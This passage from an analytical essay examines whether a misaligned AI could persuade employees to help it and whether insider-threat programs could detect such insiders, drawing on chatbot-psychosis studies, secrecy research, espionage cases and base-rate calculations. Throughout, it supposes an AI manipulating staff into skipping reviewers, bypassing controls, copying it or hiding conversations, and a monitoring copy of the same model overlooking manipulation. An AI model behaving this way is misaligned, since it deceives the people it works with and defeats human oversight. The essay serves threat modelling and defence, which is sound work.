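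Such people are hard to identify, as a single report from the University of California, San Francisco shows. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) described a patient whose psychosis was new and associated with chatbot use, but even this patient had earlier risk factors.

An earlier Danish study is broadly consistent with the Vanderbilt findings. According to BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?*, researchers at Aarhus University searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of AI use. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, said that prolonged use seemed to help consolidate grandiose or paranoid delusions. "Consolidate" suggests that the delusions had at least begun already. In the same article, Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatric researcher who reviewed the evidence, says there is no consensus on whether a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who was not already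 vulnerable.

It is also uncertain which causes which. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a review of possible mechanisms, calls it equally plausible that people with an existing psychiatric vulnerability are drawn to intensive chatbot use, which then makes their condition worse. The review describes a cycle that often begins with routine use for work. The user finds the chatbot competent, starts to trust it, and moves on to more personal subjects. Loneliness and stress make this more likely. At the start of this cycle, a vulnerable employee would look the same as any colleague who used the tool.

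### Why the known cases look so troubled

Each way of finding these cases is more likely to pick up people who have visibly broken down. Newspapers report deaths, arrests and lawsuits. Hospitals record people who are ill enough to need care, or whose relatives bring them in. Chail's conversations with Sarai are public only because he committed a crime and the prosecution used them. If he had dropped the plan and kept talking to the app, nobody would have had a reason to read them.

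Even among patients, doctors will miss some cases. Lee points out that a patient's chatbot use won't appear in the notes if nobody asks about it, so the Vanderbilt figure may be too low. Torous expected a wave of patients with AI psychosis at his Boston clinic and told Harvard Gazette that it never came. He thinks the press attaches the label to any case involving AI use. The public record may therefore contain too many dramatic stories about AI and too few of the real cases.

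OpenAI's figures suggest how much these searches could miss. According to Kiplinger, the company estimates that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's active users show signs of a possible mental health emergency in a given week. With more than 800 million users, that would be over half a million people. We cannot simply add them to RAND's cases, because most of them may have been ill for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. But they outnumber those cases by about ten thousand to one, and we know almost nothing about how they were doing at work.

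People whom an AI had persuaded without making them ill would be even harder to find. Suppose, for illustration, that one visible breakdown in 100 becomes public, but only one in 10,000 of these quiet cases does. Quiet cases could then be ten times as common as breakdowns, and the public record would contain ten breakdowns for every quiet case. The evidence from caught spies has a similar weakness, but it may be more serious here, because counterintelligence officers at least search for spies who are doing well, while no one has yet set out to look for contented employees acting on an AI's behalf.

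### People who are coping well

An AI might also win an insider's help without any delusion being involved. Doctors at Vanderbilt looked for people who had lost touch with reality. Lena, the engineer in the invented example, may have been right that deadlines cut tests short. She was not psychotic, so she would not count as a case in any psychiatric study. The clinical evidence is more relevant to an employee who believes that an AI has chosen them for a mission, or who will do anything to keep it from being switched off.

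The answer also depends on what "already in trouble" means. If it means diagnosed with psychosis, the claim that AI persuades only such people is wrong even for the Vanderbilt patients, since most were in a first episode. If it includes anyone who is lonely, tired, bereaved or unhappy at work, the claim may be nearly true, but only because most people fit that description at some point. According to Mehr News's summary of RAND's report, about eight per cent of people worldwide have some kind of psychotic experience during their lives. The vulnerable group is large even by that narrower measure, and many of its members probably hold responsible jobs without difficulty.

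The hospital studies make it likely that vulnerability raises the risk, but most persuaded insiders could still show no visible vulnerability. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, 500 of whom are in a crisis that a colleague could see, and an AI would persuade one in 100 of those and one in 1,000 of the rest. It would persuade five people in crisis and nine or ten others. About two-thirds of the persuaded employees would show no crisis, even though people in crisis were ten times as likely to be persuaded. If the AI's success rate with the others were one in 10,000, about five of the six persuaded employees would be in crisis. Nobody has measured either rate, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

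Better evidence would require researchers to record people's circumstances before those people began to rely heavily on an AI. *Manipulating Minds* calls for studies that follow people over time. To help answer this question, such a study would also need to include people in demanding jobs and ask about changed beliefs and broken rules as well as symptoms. Until someone does this, Lemoine's case is the best available reason to doubt that persuasion requires a crisis, but it is weak evidence. He had a grievance, he may have been unusually ready to see a mind in the model, and he told his employer everything. If he had kept his conclusions to himself, his managers would have seen an engineer who spent a lot of time with the system they paid him to test.

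## Does a persuaded insider have a secret that shows?

Lemoine told his managers what he believed, so Google had nothing to uncover. An employee who had decided to break the rules for an AI would probably have to hide that decision for weeks or months. People who expect visible signs can argue that keeping any secret is a strain, and that the strain should show whether the secret is contact with a foreign intelligence officer, an affair or an AI's request. People who expect few signs can reply that many employees keep serious secrets without their colleagues noticing.

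The evidence comes from surveys about everyday secrets, studies of terrorists who acted alone, and the cases of three Americans who gave away classified information. None of these people is known to have been hiding anything for an AI.

### Who has something to hide

An unwitting insider has no secret. An engineer who runs a harmful script, believing it will fix a slow backup job, has no reason to be nervous or evasive. They might mention the script over lunch, and a colleague who knew the backup system might realise that something was wrong. In that case, the engineer's openness would protect the company better than looking for signs of guilt.

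A witting insider may have to hide an act, a belief or a relationship, and each would show in a different place. Copying a file usually leaves a record on a computer system. An insider who believes the company is concealing a danger is likely to reveal that belief in conversation, since people argue about things they care about. An attachment to an AI would show mostly on the insider's phone and in how they spend their evenings.

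Few insiders would need to hide all of these. Someone devoted to an AI might talk about it freely, as many of the Reddit users in Lopez's account did, and hide only a plan to copy it. Lena, the engineer in the invented example, hid very little because she expected to explain herself once the tests were done.

### How people carry secrets

Psychologists used to study secrecy mainly as the act of holding back information in conversation. Slepian, Chun and Mason (2017), in *The Experience of Secrecy*, defined it instead as the intention to keep information from at least one other person. On this definition, someone who cheats on a partner during a business trip has a secret at once, days before the partner asks how the trip went.

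In each of their first three studies, they gave 200 people a list of 38 kinds of experience, including theft, infidelity, cheating at work and holding a particular belief or ideology. On average, participants were keeping 13 of these secret and had never told anyone about five of them. In the second study, participants estimated that in the past month they had thought about each secret an average of 4.24 times when they had no need to hide it, and had actively hidden it in conversation only 1.77 times. In the third study, the figures were 4.82 and 2.44.

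A colleague would therefore have few chances to see someone hide a typical secret. An insider's secret would presumably come up more often, because colleagues talk about work. The averages also combine trivial secrets with serious ones, and someone planning to sabotage their employer would surely think about it more than four times a month.

The harm from keeping a secret also seems to be mostly private. Slepian and colleagues found that people whose minds wandered to a secret more often reported lower well-being, but that having to hide it more often made no further difference. *How Much Is It Weighing on You?*, which developed a scale for measuring the burden of a secret, found that people who felt under pressure to reveal one were more anxious and depressed at the time, but that the pressure did not predict later changes in either. These studies relied on self-reports, so they measure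 how a secret feels to the person keeping it, not whether anyone else can tell.

A secret kept for a cause may be less of a burden than most. In a review of the research, Slepian (2024) notes that happy secrets, such as a planned marriage proposal, often energise people. He attributes this partly to motive, because the same behaviour can tire people who feel forced into it and energise those who want to do it. People also feel less inauthentic when they concentrate on how their secrecy helps others. An employee whom an AI had persuaded that an act would protect the public might feel both benefits, and the AI could remind them of the cause every day. But unlike someone planning a proposal, the employee could go to prison. Fear of being caught could easily outweigh any sense of purpose, especially if they had begun to doubt the AI.

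Even if the strain did show, it might not distinguish a disloyal employee from a loyal one. In studies with 12,211 participants altogether, Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024, *Secrets at work*) found that keeping secrets for an employer made people feel more isolated and stressed, although it also gave them a sense of status and made their work more meaningful. A researcher who cannot tell friends about an unreleased AI model may therefore seem withdrawn and tense for legitimate reasons, as may almost everyone at an intelligence agency.

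### What people let slip

Threat researchers use "leakage" to mean telling or hinting to others, before an act, what one believes or intends to do. The best evidence on leakage comes from terrorism. In 2014 Gill, Horgan and Deckert published a study of 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned a terrorist attack alone. Other people knew that the person was committed to an extremist ideology in 79 per cent of cases. Family and friends knew of the intention to commit terrorism in 64 per cent, and someone else knew details of the preparations in 58 per cent.

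Later studies found much the same. Of the 55 lone attackers in Schuurman's *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, 86 per cent had told others about their extremist convictions. The attackers were generally bad at keeping their plans secure, and most gave themselves away months or years before an attack.

RUSI (2016), a British defence and security research institute, also concluded that lone attackers in Europe often announce what they intend to do. But only 34 per cent of those it studied had shown a change in behaviour, including 50 per cent of religiously inspired attackers and 15 per cent of right-wing ones. The comparison with Gill, Horgan and Deckert's figures is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that people close to an attacker are more likely to hear something than to see a change in habits. The same may be true of an insider with strong beliefs.

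Leakage is more likely among terrorists than spies because many terrorists want an audience, and an attack is a single event after which secrecy no longer matters. A spy who wants to continue for years has to avoid being found out. The figures for insiders are lower. In the exfiltration study by Jaros and colleagues, public sources recorded someone noticing worrying or changed behaviour in well under half of the cases, although that is a broader measure than leakage.

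On the other hand, the terrorism studies avoid one weakness in the evidence from caught spies. A spy who told nobody may never appear in any database, but a completed attack rarely goes unnoticed, so researchers can count attackers who told nobody. Studies that include failed plots will still overstate leakage somewhat, because talking about a plot makes it easier to stop.

How closely a persuaded insider resembles a lone attacker depends on what the insider has been persuaded to do. An employee who plans to smuggle out documents once, to warn the public of a danger, has a cause, an audience and a single act to prepare for, as a lone attacker does, and might well complain to friends beforehand. An employee who gives an AI continuing access to a system has the same reasons as a spy to stay quiet.

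Whether a secret shows also depends on what people reveal and to whom. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* used court records of Americans inspired by Islamic State. They tended to express support for the group publicly, in writing and online, but more often shared their intentions and detailed plans with accomplices, in speech. If an insider's only accomplice is an AI, the insider might tell the AI the plans while colleagues hear only the beliefs. At an AI company, those beliefs might be that managers are careless about safety, an opinion many loyal employees share.

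### Messages, money and accomplices

David Slater's correspondent won him over with written messages, as an AI would. After retiring from the US Army as a lieutenant colonel, he took a civilian job with the Air Force at US Strategic Command in Nebraska, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. According to *‘My Secret Informant Love’* (2025), he worked in a classified area, held a top-secret clearance from August 2021 to April 2022, and attended briefings about Russia's war in Ukraine.

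From about February to April 2022, Slater passed on some of what he had learned to someone on a foreign dating site who claimed to be a woman in Ukraine. They used the site's chat feature and email, according to Nebraska Public Media (2025). When the Justice Department announced the indictment, it said he had sent information classified as secret. The information covered military targets and Russian military capabilities, according to the military news site Task & Purpose. Slater pleaded guilty in July 2025 to one count of conspiracy, and prosecutors dropped two other counts. The Associated Press's *Retired US Army officer sentenced to nearly 6 years for sharing classified* (2025) reports that he received 70 months in prison and a $25,000 fine.

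Task & Purpose reported after his plea that the correspondent had called him "secret informant love" and "secret agent". With these endearments, the correspondent praised him for doing what he should have refused to do and made secrecy part of the romance. Keeping the secret may therefore have felt less burdensome and made him feel closer to the correspondent. An AI could write such messages to many employees at once.

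Colleagues could have seen Slater attending briefings that were part of his job. The affection, requests for information and disclosures were all in the messages. He passed on what he learned in briefings, so he did not need to download or copy a file, the kind of act that user activity monitoring detects best. His manner may have changed that spring, but the prosecution did not depend on whether anyone noticed.

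Slater's messages and his clearance both ended in about April 2022. Someone may have discovered the correspondence by then, or he may have lost his access for another reason. A few weeks of messages were enough for him to do serious harm.

If an insider-threat program had looked in the right place, it could have found one familiar sign, Slater's close online relationship with a woman who said she lived in Ukraine. Directive 3 probably required him to report that relationship, but it might not cover one with an AI that used the same endearments.

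Slater also thought he was writing to a woman. Many people would presumably be harder to win over if they knew they were talking to a machine, although some grow attached to chatbots they know are artificial. But an AI could pretend to be human, as an agent did in the AISI incident. The insider would then again have an undisclosed contact with what seemed to be a person, and might have to report it.

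Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst with a top-secret clearance, had much more to hide. He sold at least 92 sensitive military documents for $42,000 through a resident of Hong Kong, according to The New Arab's *US soldier jailed for selling defense secrets to China*. The Justice Department said he believed his contact had ties to the Chinese government. He was 25 when a judge sentenced him to 84 months in prison.

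Schultz had to take documents from government systems and handle a sum of money that was large for a sergeant. He also involved other people. A US attorney quoted in The Tullahoma News' *Military analyst pleads guilty to conspiracy and bribery charges* said Schultz had "conspired to corrupt other members of our military". Any soldier he approached could have reported him.

Judging by their sentences, both men had about equally serious secrets, but Schultz's arrangement gave others many more chances to notice his. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that the traces depend heavily on what the insider has to do, receive and share, and less on simply having a secret. An insider working with an AI might resemble Slater more than Schultz, unless the AI paid for the help or asked the insider to recruit others.

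### Traces that Hanssen explained away

Robert Hanssen was an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. His spying contributed to the execution of at least three secret U.S. sources. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) is an unusually thorough account of what other people could have noticed. The investigators obtained more than 368,000 pages of records and held over 200 interviews, including with Hanssen's family, friends and colleagues. They also questioned Hanssen at length.

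People around him repeatedly came across signs of trouble, though to his colleagues his life looked completely unlike a spy's. He had a wife and six children, attended Mass every day and held strongly anti-communist views. He did not drink heavily, take drugs or gamble, and he avoided showy spending.

| When | What someone noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | His wife found him reading a message from Soviet military intelligence in their basement | He played it down. By his own account, he confessed to a priest, who absolved him and suggested giving the money to charity |
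| About 1987 | Colleagues learned that he had revealed sensitive information to a Soviet defector | They tried informally to limit his access. A supervisor knew but did not document it |
| 1990 | His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, heard about $5,000 in unexplained cash in Hanssen's drawer and reported it | A supervisor dismissed the concern, partly because no rule required him to pass it on |
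| 1992–94 | Hanssen broke into colleagues' computers, grew nervous and reported it himself | Managers accepted that he was exposing a weakness in the FBI's security |
| 1995–2001 | Computer specialists found that he had tried to install password-breaking software | He said he had needed it to connect a colour printer. Nothing went into his personnel or security file |

Hanssen's secret showed many times, but each person saw only a small part of it and usually had an innocent explanation. The brother-in-law and the supervisor later remembered their conversation very differently. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that Hanssen had escaped detection because of the FBI's weak internal security, not because he was especially clever. He searched the FBI's case system for his own name and address to find out whether he was under investigation. The FBI could have found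 those searches in the system's records, but it did not review the records unless someone had alleged wrongdoing.

Hindsight makes these events look more obvious than they were, since the investigators already knew that Hanssen was a spy. An agent with an odd story about a printer has usually just broken a computer rule. But his wife understood a message from Soviet intelligence at the time, without hindsight.

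An insider persuaded by an AI might leave only some of these traces. There might be no cash in a drawer, and a spouse looking over the insider's shoulder would see an ordinary conversation with an assistant. Misuse of computers is more likely to remain a sign, because the insider might also need to open files or change settings without permission. But an AI that knew the company's rules could help the insider prepare a better excuse than one about a colour printer. Lena would say, and believe, that she was running tests the company had skipped.

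### An AI as the confidant

Hanssen could not keep his secret entirely to himself. By his account he confessed to priests more than once, and in 1991 he suggested that the KGB try to recruit his closest friend. Many people with a serious secret want to tell someone, and the people they tell can reveal it. People who expect few signs can argue that an AI would remove this risk, because an insider who could discuss everything with it at any hour would feel less need to tell a friend or spouse.

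Research on human confidants gives this argument some support. According to Slepian, people who receive support when they confide a secret feel better able to cope with it and dwell on it less. They prefer confidants who are compassionate and nonjudgmental, and those who push them towards helpful action. An AI seeking someone's help could easily seem to have both qualities. Human confidants are more likely to pass on a secret if they find it morally objectionable, because they want to punish the person. An AI that had proposed the act would have no reason to do this.

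But these findings are about people who confided in other people, and confiding in an AI may bring less relief, or none. They are also about how people cope with a secret, and a person who copes better might still tell a friend. Slepian also notes that a confidant can become an unwanted reminder of a secret. An AI that raised the plan every day might keep the insider thinking about it, which is the part of secrecy most closely linked to lower well-being.

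The chatbot cases give mixed evidence. As the argument would predict, Chail discussed his plan with Sarai but told his family that he was about to join the Royal Marines. He might have lied to them even without a chatbot, though, since most families would try to stop an assassination. Lemoine had long conversations with LaMDA and still told his managers, a lawyer and a newspaper what he believed. The Reddit users in Lopez's account posted their AI's messages for strangers to read. But neither Lemoine nor the Reddit users were trying to keep a secret, and cases in which an AI did satisfy someone's need to talk would be much less likely to become public.

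The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues found no measurable withdrawal from other people over three weeks. This bears on the question only indirectly, because people can have lunch with the same colleagues every day and still stop telling them anything important.

Confiding in an AI also tends to create a written record, unlike talking to a priest or a spouse. If the insider used the employer's assistant, the company might hold a full account of the plan. If they used a chatbot on a private phone, the provider might hold the record but have no reason to look for it. Slater's messages also contained almost everything an investigator would want, and his colleagues couldn't see them. Confiding in an AI could therefore mean that friends and colleagues hear less, while anyone with the authority and a reason to read the conversations has better evidence.

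## Could a program pick out the persuaded insider?

A warning sign helps an insider-threat program only if it reaches someone who can act on it and is much more common among disloyal employees than loyal ones. Several people noticed that something was wrong with Robert Hanssen, and he went on spying for years. An insider persuaded by an AI might leave clear evidence in a chat log that nobody reads, and might also behave in ways that colleagues notice but that thousands of loyal people share.

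Most of the evidence on how investigators catch insiders concerns Americans who spied for foreign governments. Two recent incidents, one at a US government agency and one at OpenAI, provide some evidence about chatbot records, but nobody has suggested that an AI persuaded either person. Nobody knows how common persuaded insiders are, so calculations about them have to use invented numbers.

### How investigators catch spies

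When US authorities catch a spy, they often do so early. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* covers 148 Americans who committed espionage between 1945 and 1998. The authorities stopped 47 per cent of them within their first year, including 26 per cent at their first attempt, before they could do any damage. They stopped only about one in six civilians at the first attempt, compared with 37 per cent of military offenders.

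Newer figures are similar. In Herbig's latest group, who began between 1990 and 2015, the authorities intercepted 28 per cent before they passed anything, and another 21 per cent spied for less than a year. Both databases leave out spies who were never caught, so these figures don't show that a new spy has an even chance of arrest within a year. The figures also measure how long the spying lasted, not how long the spy stayed free, so someone who spied for a month and was arrested more than ten years later would count as a short case.

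Whether spies were caught early depended heavily on how they made contact. According to Fischer, the authorities intercepted almost 40 per cent of volunteers before they could pass anything, but only 7 per cent of recruits. Many volunteers approached an embassy that the FBI was already watching. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, counted at least 16 Americans since 1976 who had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets. The FBI met all of them, bought what they had and arrested them. Another would-be spy threw a package of classified material over the embassy wall with a note asking for money. The Soviets thought it was a bomb and called the fire department, which took it away.

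Taylor and Snow found that the share of known spies stopped at their first attempt rose from 23 per cent before 1978 to 38 per cent afterwards. They attribute much of the rise to a 1978 law that created a special court to approve electronic surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. Herbig emphasises that many spies in the 1980s were young enlisted soldiers who tried to make money and usually failed. Both explanations could be right, since a clumsy volunteer is easier to catch when the FBI can lawfully listen to the embassy's telephone. Either way, the FBI found these people by watching the buyer, so it did not need to know about their debts or divorces.

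For spies who get past this surveillance, the greatest danger is often someone on the other side, who can name them however careful they are at home. *How Spies Are Caught*, an undated companion to Fischer's article, attributes about half of the arrests of cleared Americans to a defector from the foreign intelligence service, or to an American agent or friend inside it.

Nathan Laatsch worked in the Insider Threat Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency and held a top-secret clearance, so he probably knew more than most spies about how the US government looks for insiders. According to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty to trying to give classified*, in March 2025 he emailed an offer of classified information to an account he thought belonged to a friendly foreign government. An FBI agent replied. Laatsch then copied secrets from his workstation onto notebook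 paper, sometimes hid the notes in his socks or lunchbox, and left a thumb drive in a Virginia park. FBI agents arrested him that May, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026. A judge is due to sentence him in January 2027.

Laatsch was not desperate for money. Gokmen (2026), in *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info*, reports that he wanted foreign citizenship and said he did not need "material compensation". MCAC's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* (2025) quotes the email in which he wrote that he did not "agree or align with the values of this administration", a grievance many loyal civil servants could have shared. Copying by hand also avoided a large download, which monitoring software might have detected.

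The offer itself exposed him. The FBI began its operation after a tip that someone had made an offer, and hardly any loyal employees email a foreign government to offer it secrets.

### What changes without a foreign service

An insider persuaded by an AI might never have to make such an offer. If the AI started the conversation, the insider would not need to call an embassy or look for a buyer. This person would be more like the recruits in Fischer's data, whom the authorities rarely intercepted, than like the volunteers.

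Sources inside foreign intelligence services wouldn't help the FBI either, because a misaligned AI has no officers who might defect. An undercover FBI agent could pose as a foreign official because Laatsch didn't know who would answer his email. It would be much harder to imitate an assistant that someone had talked with every day for months. A company could use the assistant to test its staff's loyalty, but it would then be tempting them to do what it feared. The older methods would become useful again if the AI sent the insider to a human accomplice or a foreign government.

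On the other hand, the employer might have a record of everything the recruiter said, because a workplace assistant may make its approach on the employer's own system, whereas a foreign officer does so over dinner or in a hotel room. The assistant also talks with many other people, so one discovery could lead to more. If a colleague of Lena, the engineer in the invented example, had reported what the assistant asked her to do, security staff could have searched for every conversation in which it asked someone to skip a second reviewer. That search might reveal several insiders at once, as a well-informed defector can.

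The search would work only if the company had kept the logs, the AI could not alter them, and somebody had a reason to look. Employees who refuse an improper request do not always report it. *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019) describes Clyde Conrad, an American soldier who sold NATO war plans to Hungarian intelligence. He asked at least four Army colleagues to join an illegal money-making scheme, and none reported him. One later told investigators he had assumed that Conrad "had something going", like almost everyone else in the Army then.

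An odd request from an AI may seem even less worth reporting, because chatbots often suggest things that make no sense. The first requests may also be harmless. Conrad had Roderick Ramsay photograph people and carry money between countries before asking him for classified documents. A security officer might have found those errands strange, but an AI's request for a colleague's report probably wouldn't seem odd.

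### Must staff report a relationship with an AI?

Directive 3 dates from 2017, before ChatGPT existed, and its rules on relationships concern foreign nationals and foreign intelligence services. A cleared analyst clearly has to report falling in love with someone in another country, but it is much less clear whether the same applies to a chatbot, even one that a foreign company runs, because a chatbot has no nationality.

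Agencies and companies can ask employees for more than the directive requires. Many of their internal rules are not public, so some may already ask about AI relationships. Guidance on AI and insider risk has begun to appear. A rule based on Pistillo and colleagues' 2026 memorandum would cover what the AI does but not what employees must disclose about their attachment to it.

A rule requiring staff to report attachment to an AI would be hard to write. It would apply to most of them if it covered every AI they used regularly. If it covered only affection or dependence, people would have to admit to something embarrassing that they might not have recognised in themselves. If employees resembled ChatGPT users in general, OpenAI's estimate of how many show heightened attachment in a given week would mean about 1,500 people in a workforce of a million, most of whom would have nothing else to report.

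It might be better to require employees to report what an AI asks them to do. Directive 3 already requires staff to report contact with a foreign intelligence service, whether or not they liked the person they met. A similar rule could cover any AI that asked an employee to bypass a control, share restricted material or keep a conversation secret. Employees could follow that rule without revealing anything about their private lives. An employee who had been fully persuaded would probably ignore it, but colleagues might follow it, and their reports could lead investigators to the AI.

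### Which conversations leave a record

Without such reports, how much an employer can learn depends on where the conversations take place. The table lists what employers can usually learn in each place, though they differ in what records they keep.

| Where the person talks to the AI | What the employer may have | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's own assistant | The full conversation, under the employee's name | Almost everything, if nobody has a reason to read it |
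| A public chatbot on a work computer | A record of visits to the site, and alerts about uploaded files | Arguments, requests and material that the person retypes |
| A private account on a private phone | Nothing | The whole relationship. The provider may have a record but no reason to look |
| An account in someone else's name | Nothing | The whole relationship, and the link to the employee |

Private accounts matter because many people use AI tools without permission. ITPro's *CISA's interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT* cites a survey by the security company BlackFog in which nearly half of workers admitted doing so at work. It also describes a case revealed by Politico, in which Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uploaded government documents to ChatGPT. The Department of Homeland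 Security had blocked ChatGPT for its other employees at the time. The uploads set off security features meant to prevent theft or accidental disclosure. A subsequent internal review found no classified files, although some contracting documents were marked "for official use only". A CISA spokeswoman said that he had permission to use ChatGPT and that his use was brief and limited.

The alerts worked as intended here, even though the user ran the agency. But they responded to files leaving a government system, so they would have had no file to detect if an official had asked ChatGPT whether the agency was hiding something from the public and come to believe its answer. The case also shows that an alert can correctly flag an upload and still be little evidence of whether the person is loyal.

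In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with illegally using a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI's security team had found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors say someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to ask how to capture audio, listen live and encrypt a memory card. Alfozan's lawyer calls the allegations "wholly out of character" and points out that prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government.

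Prosecutors say the chatbot gave technical help to Alfozan, who already had a plan, and nobody has suggested that an AI persuaded him to do anything. The case is relevant because of where the evidence was. If the allegations are true, he asked his most revealing questions through an account in another person's name, and OpenAI's staff worked back from a piece of hardware to a suspect. Other evidence came from ordinary security work. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, cameras recorded Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September. Staff later found a second recorder in an unattended bag with his wallet and identification.

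The questions to the chatbot would have been weak evidence without the recorder, because musicians, hobbyists and parents building a baby monitor might also ask how to record sound continuously. Even if a program had been able to read the questions earlier, it would still have had to distinguish the person planning a crime from the others.

OpenAI says it used its own models to identify the employee. Adam Pilton, a cybersecurity adviser quoted in Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, thinks people did the main investigative work and the AI helped. He adds that an AI provider may be able to read its users' stored conversations. Reports have not named the chatbot in this case, but an AI company could also provide an employee's private account, which would give it access to evidence few other employers could see. Using that access to look for disloyal staff would be a serious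 intrusion.

### The arithmetic of rare betrayals

Even if a program had all the records it needed, picking out persuaded insiders would be very difficult because their base rate, meaning their share of the whole workforce, would be low.

In a hypothetical workforce of 1,000,000 people, an AI has persuaded 10 to break the rules. According to Taylor and Snow, under 0.001 per cent of people with access to classified information ever commit treason, which is fewer than 10 in a million. The rate for AI persuasion could be much higher or lower. In this example, 60 per cent of the persuaded insiders show a certain sign, such as heavy emotional reliance on a chatbot, and so do 5 per cent of everyone else.

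The program would flag 6 of the 10 insiders and about 50,000 loyal employees, so only about one in 8,300 of the people it flagged would be an insider. That is still 12 times the rate among all employees, so the sign is informative. If each review took an hour, it would take about 28 people working full time for a year to get through the list. Continuous vetting already has a large backlog of follow-up investigations.

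The result is worse if most persuaded insiders are like Lena. If only 20 per cent of insiders show the sign, the program would still flag about 50,000 loyal employees, but only 2 of the 10 insiders.

In a smaller organisation, a firm of 5,000 people with one persuaded insider, the first version of the sign would flag about 250 loyal employees and have a 60 per cent chance of flagging the insider. A security team could talk to 250 people, but the task looks easier than in a larger organisation mainly because the example assumes that the firm has an insider. At a rate of 10 in a million, only about one in 20 firms of this size would have one, and the other 19 would each question some 250 people with no insider to find.

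The total number of innocent people flagged would also grow over time. If a random 5 per cent of loyal employees showed the sign each year, about 40 per cent would have shown it at least once within ten years.

Some signs cannot do much better even in principle, because so many people have them. Heuer's *The Insider Espionage Threat* cites a 1990s estimate that a third of Silicon Valley's engineers were foreign-born. If that were still true, a foreign-born engineer there would be at most three times as likely as the average engineer to be an insider, and only if every insider were foreign-born. There is no reason to expect that of insiders persuaded by an AI.

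Suppose 6 of the 10 insiders in the larger workforce show a particular sign. For a flagged person to be as likely as not an insider, only 6 of the nearly one million loyal employees could show it too. Few moods, habits or opinions are that rare, though Laatsch's email offering secrets to a foreign government probably was. The nearest equivalent for an AI might be a message from the AI asking an employee to get round a control, but researchers who test AI models for bad behaviour would produce many such messages in their work.

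### When two signs are really one

Program managers do not rely on a single sign, and combining signs can help a great deal. Suppose a second sign is as common as the first, appearing in 60 per cent of insiders and 5 per cent of others, and that within each group, people who show one sign are no more or less likely to show the other. Flagging only people who show both would reduce the number of loyal employees flagged from 50,000 to 2,500, and the number of insiders flagged from 6 to an average of 3.6.

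The table shows what happens in several invented cases. Decimals are averages over many workforces of the same kind.

| Workforce and rule | Insiders flagged | Loyal employees flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 staff, 10 insiders: one sign, in 60% of insiders | 6 | 50,000 | 1 in 8,300 |
| Same workforce: one sign, in 20% of insiders | 2 | 50,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
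| Same workforce: two independent signs, each in 60% | 3.6 | 2,500 | 1 in 700 |
| Same workforce: three independent signs, each in 60% | 2.2 | 125 | 1 in 59 |
| Same workforce: two overlapping signs | 4.8 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 5,000 staff, 1 insider: one sign, in 60% of insiders | 0.6 | 250 | 1 in 420 |
| Same firm: one sign, in 20% of insiders | 0.2 | 250 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Same firm: two independent signs, each in 60% | 0.36 | 12 or 13 | 1 in 36 |

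A program that required three independent signs might have a list short enough to investigate properly, but it would miss nearly eight of the ten insiders.

The proposed signs of AI persuasion are unlikely to be independent. Someone who is lonely after a divorce may talk to a chatbot for hours, come to depend on it, hide this out of embarrassment and stop going to lunch with colleagues. A checklist would count four signs, although all of them came from the divorce. The row for overlapping signs assumes that, among people who show the first sign, 40 per cent of loyal employees and 80 per cent of insiders also show the second. The second sign then doubles the odds that a flagged person is an insider, whereas an independent sign would multiply them by 12. A program that treated overlapping signs as independent would therefore greatly overestimate those odds.

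A more useful second sign would come from a different source, such as an approval that lacks the required second reviewer, because loneliness doesn't usually lead people to skip reviewers. But by then the employee has broken a rule and may already have done what the AI persuaded them to do.

Searching conversations for manipulation by the AI, instead of looking for suspicious employees, also has a base-rate problem. If a million employees each exchanged 20 messages a day with an assistant, and a detector wrongly flagged one message in 10,000, staff would have 2,000 false alarms to check every day. They would probably need another AI to help, and if it were a copy of the same misaligned model, it might overlook the manipulative messages. But a false alarm about a message is easier to correct than one about a person, because someone can read what the assistant wrote and check whether it was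 true before anyone questions an employee. If the company did find manipulation, it would also know that everyone else who used the assistant might have been exposed to it.

### The cost of reading private conversations

People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages, debts and quarrels with their managers. An employer that read these conversations to find persuaded insiders would learn all of this about its loyal staff too. The information could affect a promotion or a dismissal, even if the employer had promised to use it only for security. A collection of employees' secrets would also be valuable to a blackmailer or a foreign intelligence service. The people reading the conversations may not always be trustworthy either, since Laatsch himself worked in an insider-threat office.

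Monitoring could also stop people from seeking help. Adjudicators may not hold counselling, on its own, against an employee, but that rule does little good if employees fear losing their jobs for admitting distress. An employee who learned that security staff were reading chats about depression might stop talking about it. Many others would move to a private phone. The employer would then no longer see the conversations it had wanted to see, but would still collect those of people who saw no reason to hide.

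Suspicion would fall especially heavily on staff at AI companies, where many conscientious researchers would match several of the proposed signs. Many employees about to report a real danger would match them too. Federal programs are not allowed to target lawful whistleblowing, but a private company's program might be. If monitoring discouraged people from raising concerns openly, an AI could more easily convince an employee that the company would not listen and that acting secretly was the only choice.

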